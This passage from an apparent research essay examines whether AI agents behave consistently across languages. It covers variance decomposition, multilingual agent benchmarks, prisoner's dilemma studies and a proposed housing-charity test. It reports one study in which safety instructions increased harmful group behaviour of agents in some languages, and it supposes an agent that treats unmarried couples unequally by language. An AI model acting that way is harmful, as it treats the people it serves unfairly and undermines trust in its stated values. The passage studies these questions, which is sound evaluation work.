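The measure can also mislead when researchers combine languages. Suppose the target is 0, and a system always answers +1 in English and −1 in Arabic, without any noise:

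| Answers | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Arabic only | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Both languages pooled | 0 | 1 | 100% |

The pooled average is exactly on target, so all of the error counts as variance. A researcher who saw only the last row would think the system behaved at random, although it is perfectly regular in each language. Pooling makes a system with a different aim in each language look as if it has no aim.

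Dividing the variance into two parts avoids this mistake:

error = bias² + variance between languages + variance within languages.

Suppose the developers want a cohabitation score of 60, and the model averages 75 in English and 45 in Arabic, with a standard deviation of 5 in each. The average across the two languages is 60, so the pooled bias is 0. The variance is 15² = 225 between languages and 5² = 25 within them, so language accounts for 90% of the total variance.

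Incoherence also depends on the target, and people disagree about the right score for cohabitation. If the developers wanted 75 instead of 60, the pooled bias² would be 225 and the incoherence would fall from 100% to 53%, even though the model's answers hadn't changed. The two variances would still be 225 and 25, which makes them more useful for contested values. However, they can't show whether a regular difference comes from an aim or from a habit of giving low scores in Arabic.

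### The same task in several languages

Several benchmarks now give agents the same multi-step tasks in different languages. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents in English and ten other languages, using a simulated phone environment with apps such as email and a calendar. A task counted as solved if any of three attempts succeeded. On this measure, success rates were 8.8 to 18.4 percentage points lower in the other languages than in English.

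The order of difficulty stayed broadly the same, with searches the easiest and ambiguous requests the hardest. This suggests that the agents were trying to do the same things in every language but were worse at them outside English. Claude Opus 4.7 was 14.0 points worse with a single attempt and 9.1 points worse with three, so it could avoid some of its failures by trying again.

The agents caused only part of the gap. For Claude, Caciolai and colleagues attribute about 55% of it to the agent, 35% to translation and 10% to grading. In one task, which asked for events whose titles began with "Research", some translations turned "titles" into job titles.

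The researchers examined three agents more closely and found that all three spent more of their actions looking things up and fewer making changes when working outside English. When the researchers combined all the tasks, each agent seemed to use almost the same mix of tools in English as in other languages, because opposite changes on different tasks cancelled out. The differences were four to nine times as large when they compared the languages task by task, though some of that increase may be noise, since a single task involves relatively few actions.

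Other benchmarks also find that agents are less reliable outside English. *BabelArena* (Kuang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gave five models 699 tasks in 23 languages, and all five succeeded less often in languages with little training data. *WorldBench* (Ranaldi, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found agents brittle on long tasks across seven languages. All of these benchmarks measure how well an agent achieves a user's goals, so they provide little evidence about the goals it would choose for itself.

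Games leave the agent more choice. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026), Han, Huynh and colleagues had five models play the prisoner's dilemma in English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese and Arabic. In each of ten rounds, two copies of a model chose whether to cooperate. The penalty was 2 each if both cooperated and 6 each if neither did. If only one cooperated, its penalty was 10 and the other's was 0.

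Different models cooperated most in different languages, so no language made models more cooperative in general. But the Arabic and Chinese prompts described the numbers as penalties and then told the agents to maximize their reward, so a model that behaved differently in Arabic may have been following a different instruction.

The models' choices also changed when every penalty was multiplied by the same number, even though this leaves the better choice unchanged. Grok 4.20 cooperated 27% of the time at one scale and 91% at another. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study that used the same software, found that the choice between English and Vietnamese sometimes mattered as much as the choice of model.

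*Alignment Backfire* (2026) reports a more dramatic reversal in simulated groups of agents. Instructions meant to make the agents safer reduced harmful group behaviour in English but increased it in Japanese. The instructions increased it in eight of the 16 languages tested and reduced it in the other eight. If the direction in each language were random, an even split would be the most likely result, so the overall pattern is less striking than the contrast between English and Japanese.

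### The missing test

Few published tests seem to compare an agent's stated values with its actions when it can choose between contested goals over many steps and in several languages. The cohabitation example could be turned into such a test. An agent could run a simulated housing charity for a month, once in English and once in Arabic, with instructions that tell it to spend the budget well and don't mention marriage. Married and unmarried couples would apply, and the researchers would swap the couples' marital status between runs while keeping their needs the same. The agent would also rate cohabitation in both languages, in separate conversations.

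Suppose an agent reviews funding applications in English and Arabic, some of which are missing a document. It funds half of the unmarried couples in English but 30% in Arabic. If it also asked for their missing documents less often in Arabic and took longer to answer their emails, several kinds of action would contribute to the same result, as they would if it had a goal. If it put the same effort into their applications in both languages and only its final decisions differed, a habit of judgment would be a better explanation. Comparing its treatment of single applicants in the two languages would show how much of the difference came from its weaker Arabic.

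The researchers could also switch from English to Arabic halfway through the month and leave the agent's earlier decisions on file. An agent with unified goals should continue the policy it began in English, unless the Arabic messages gave it a relevant new fact. An agent with different goals in the two languages might start turning down couples like those it had just funded.
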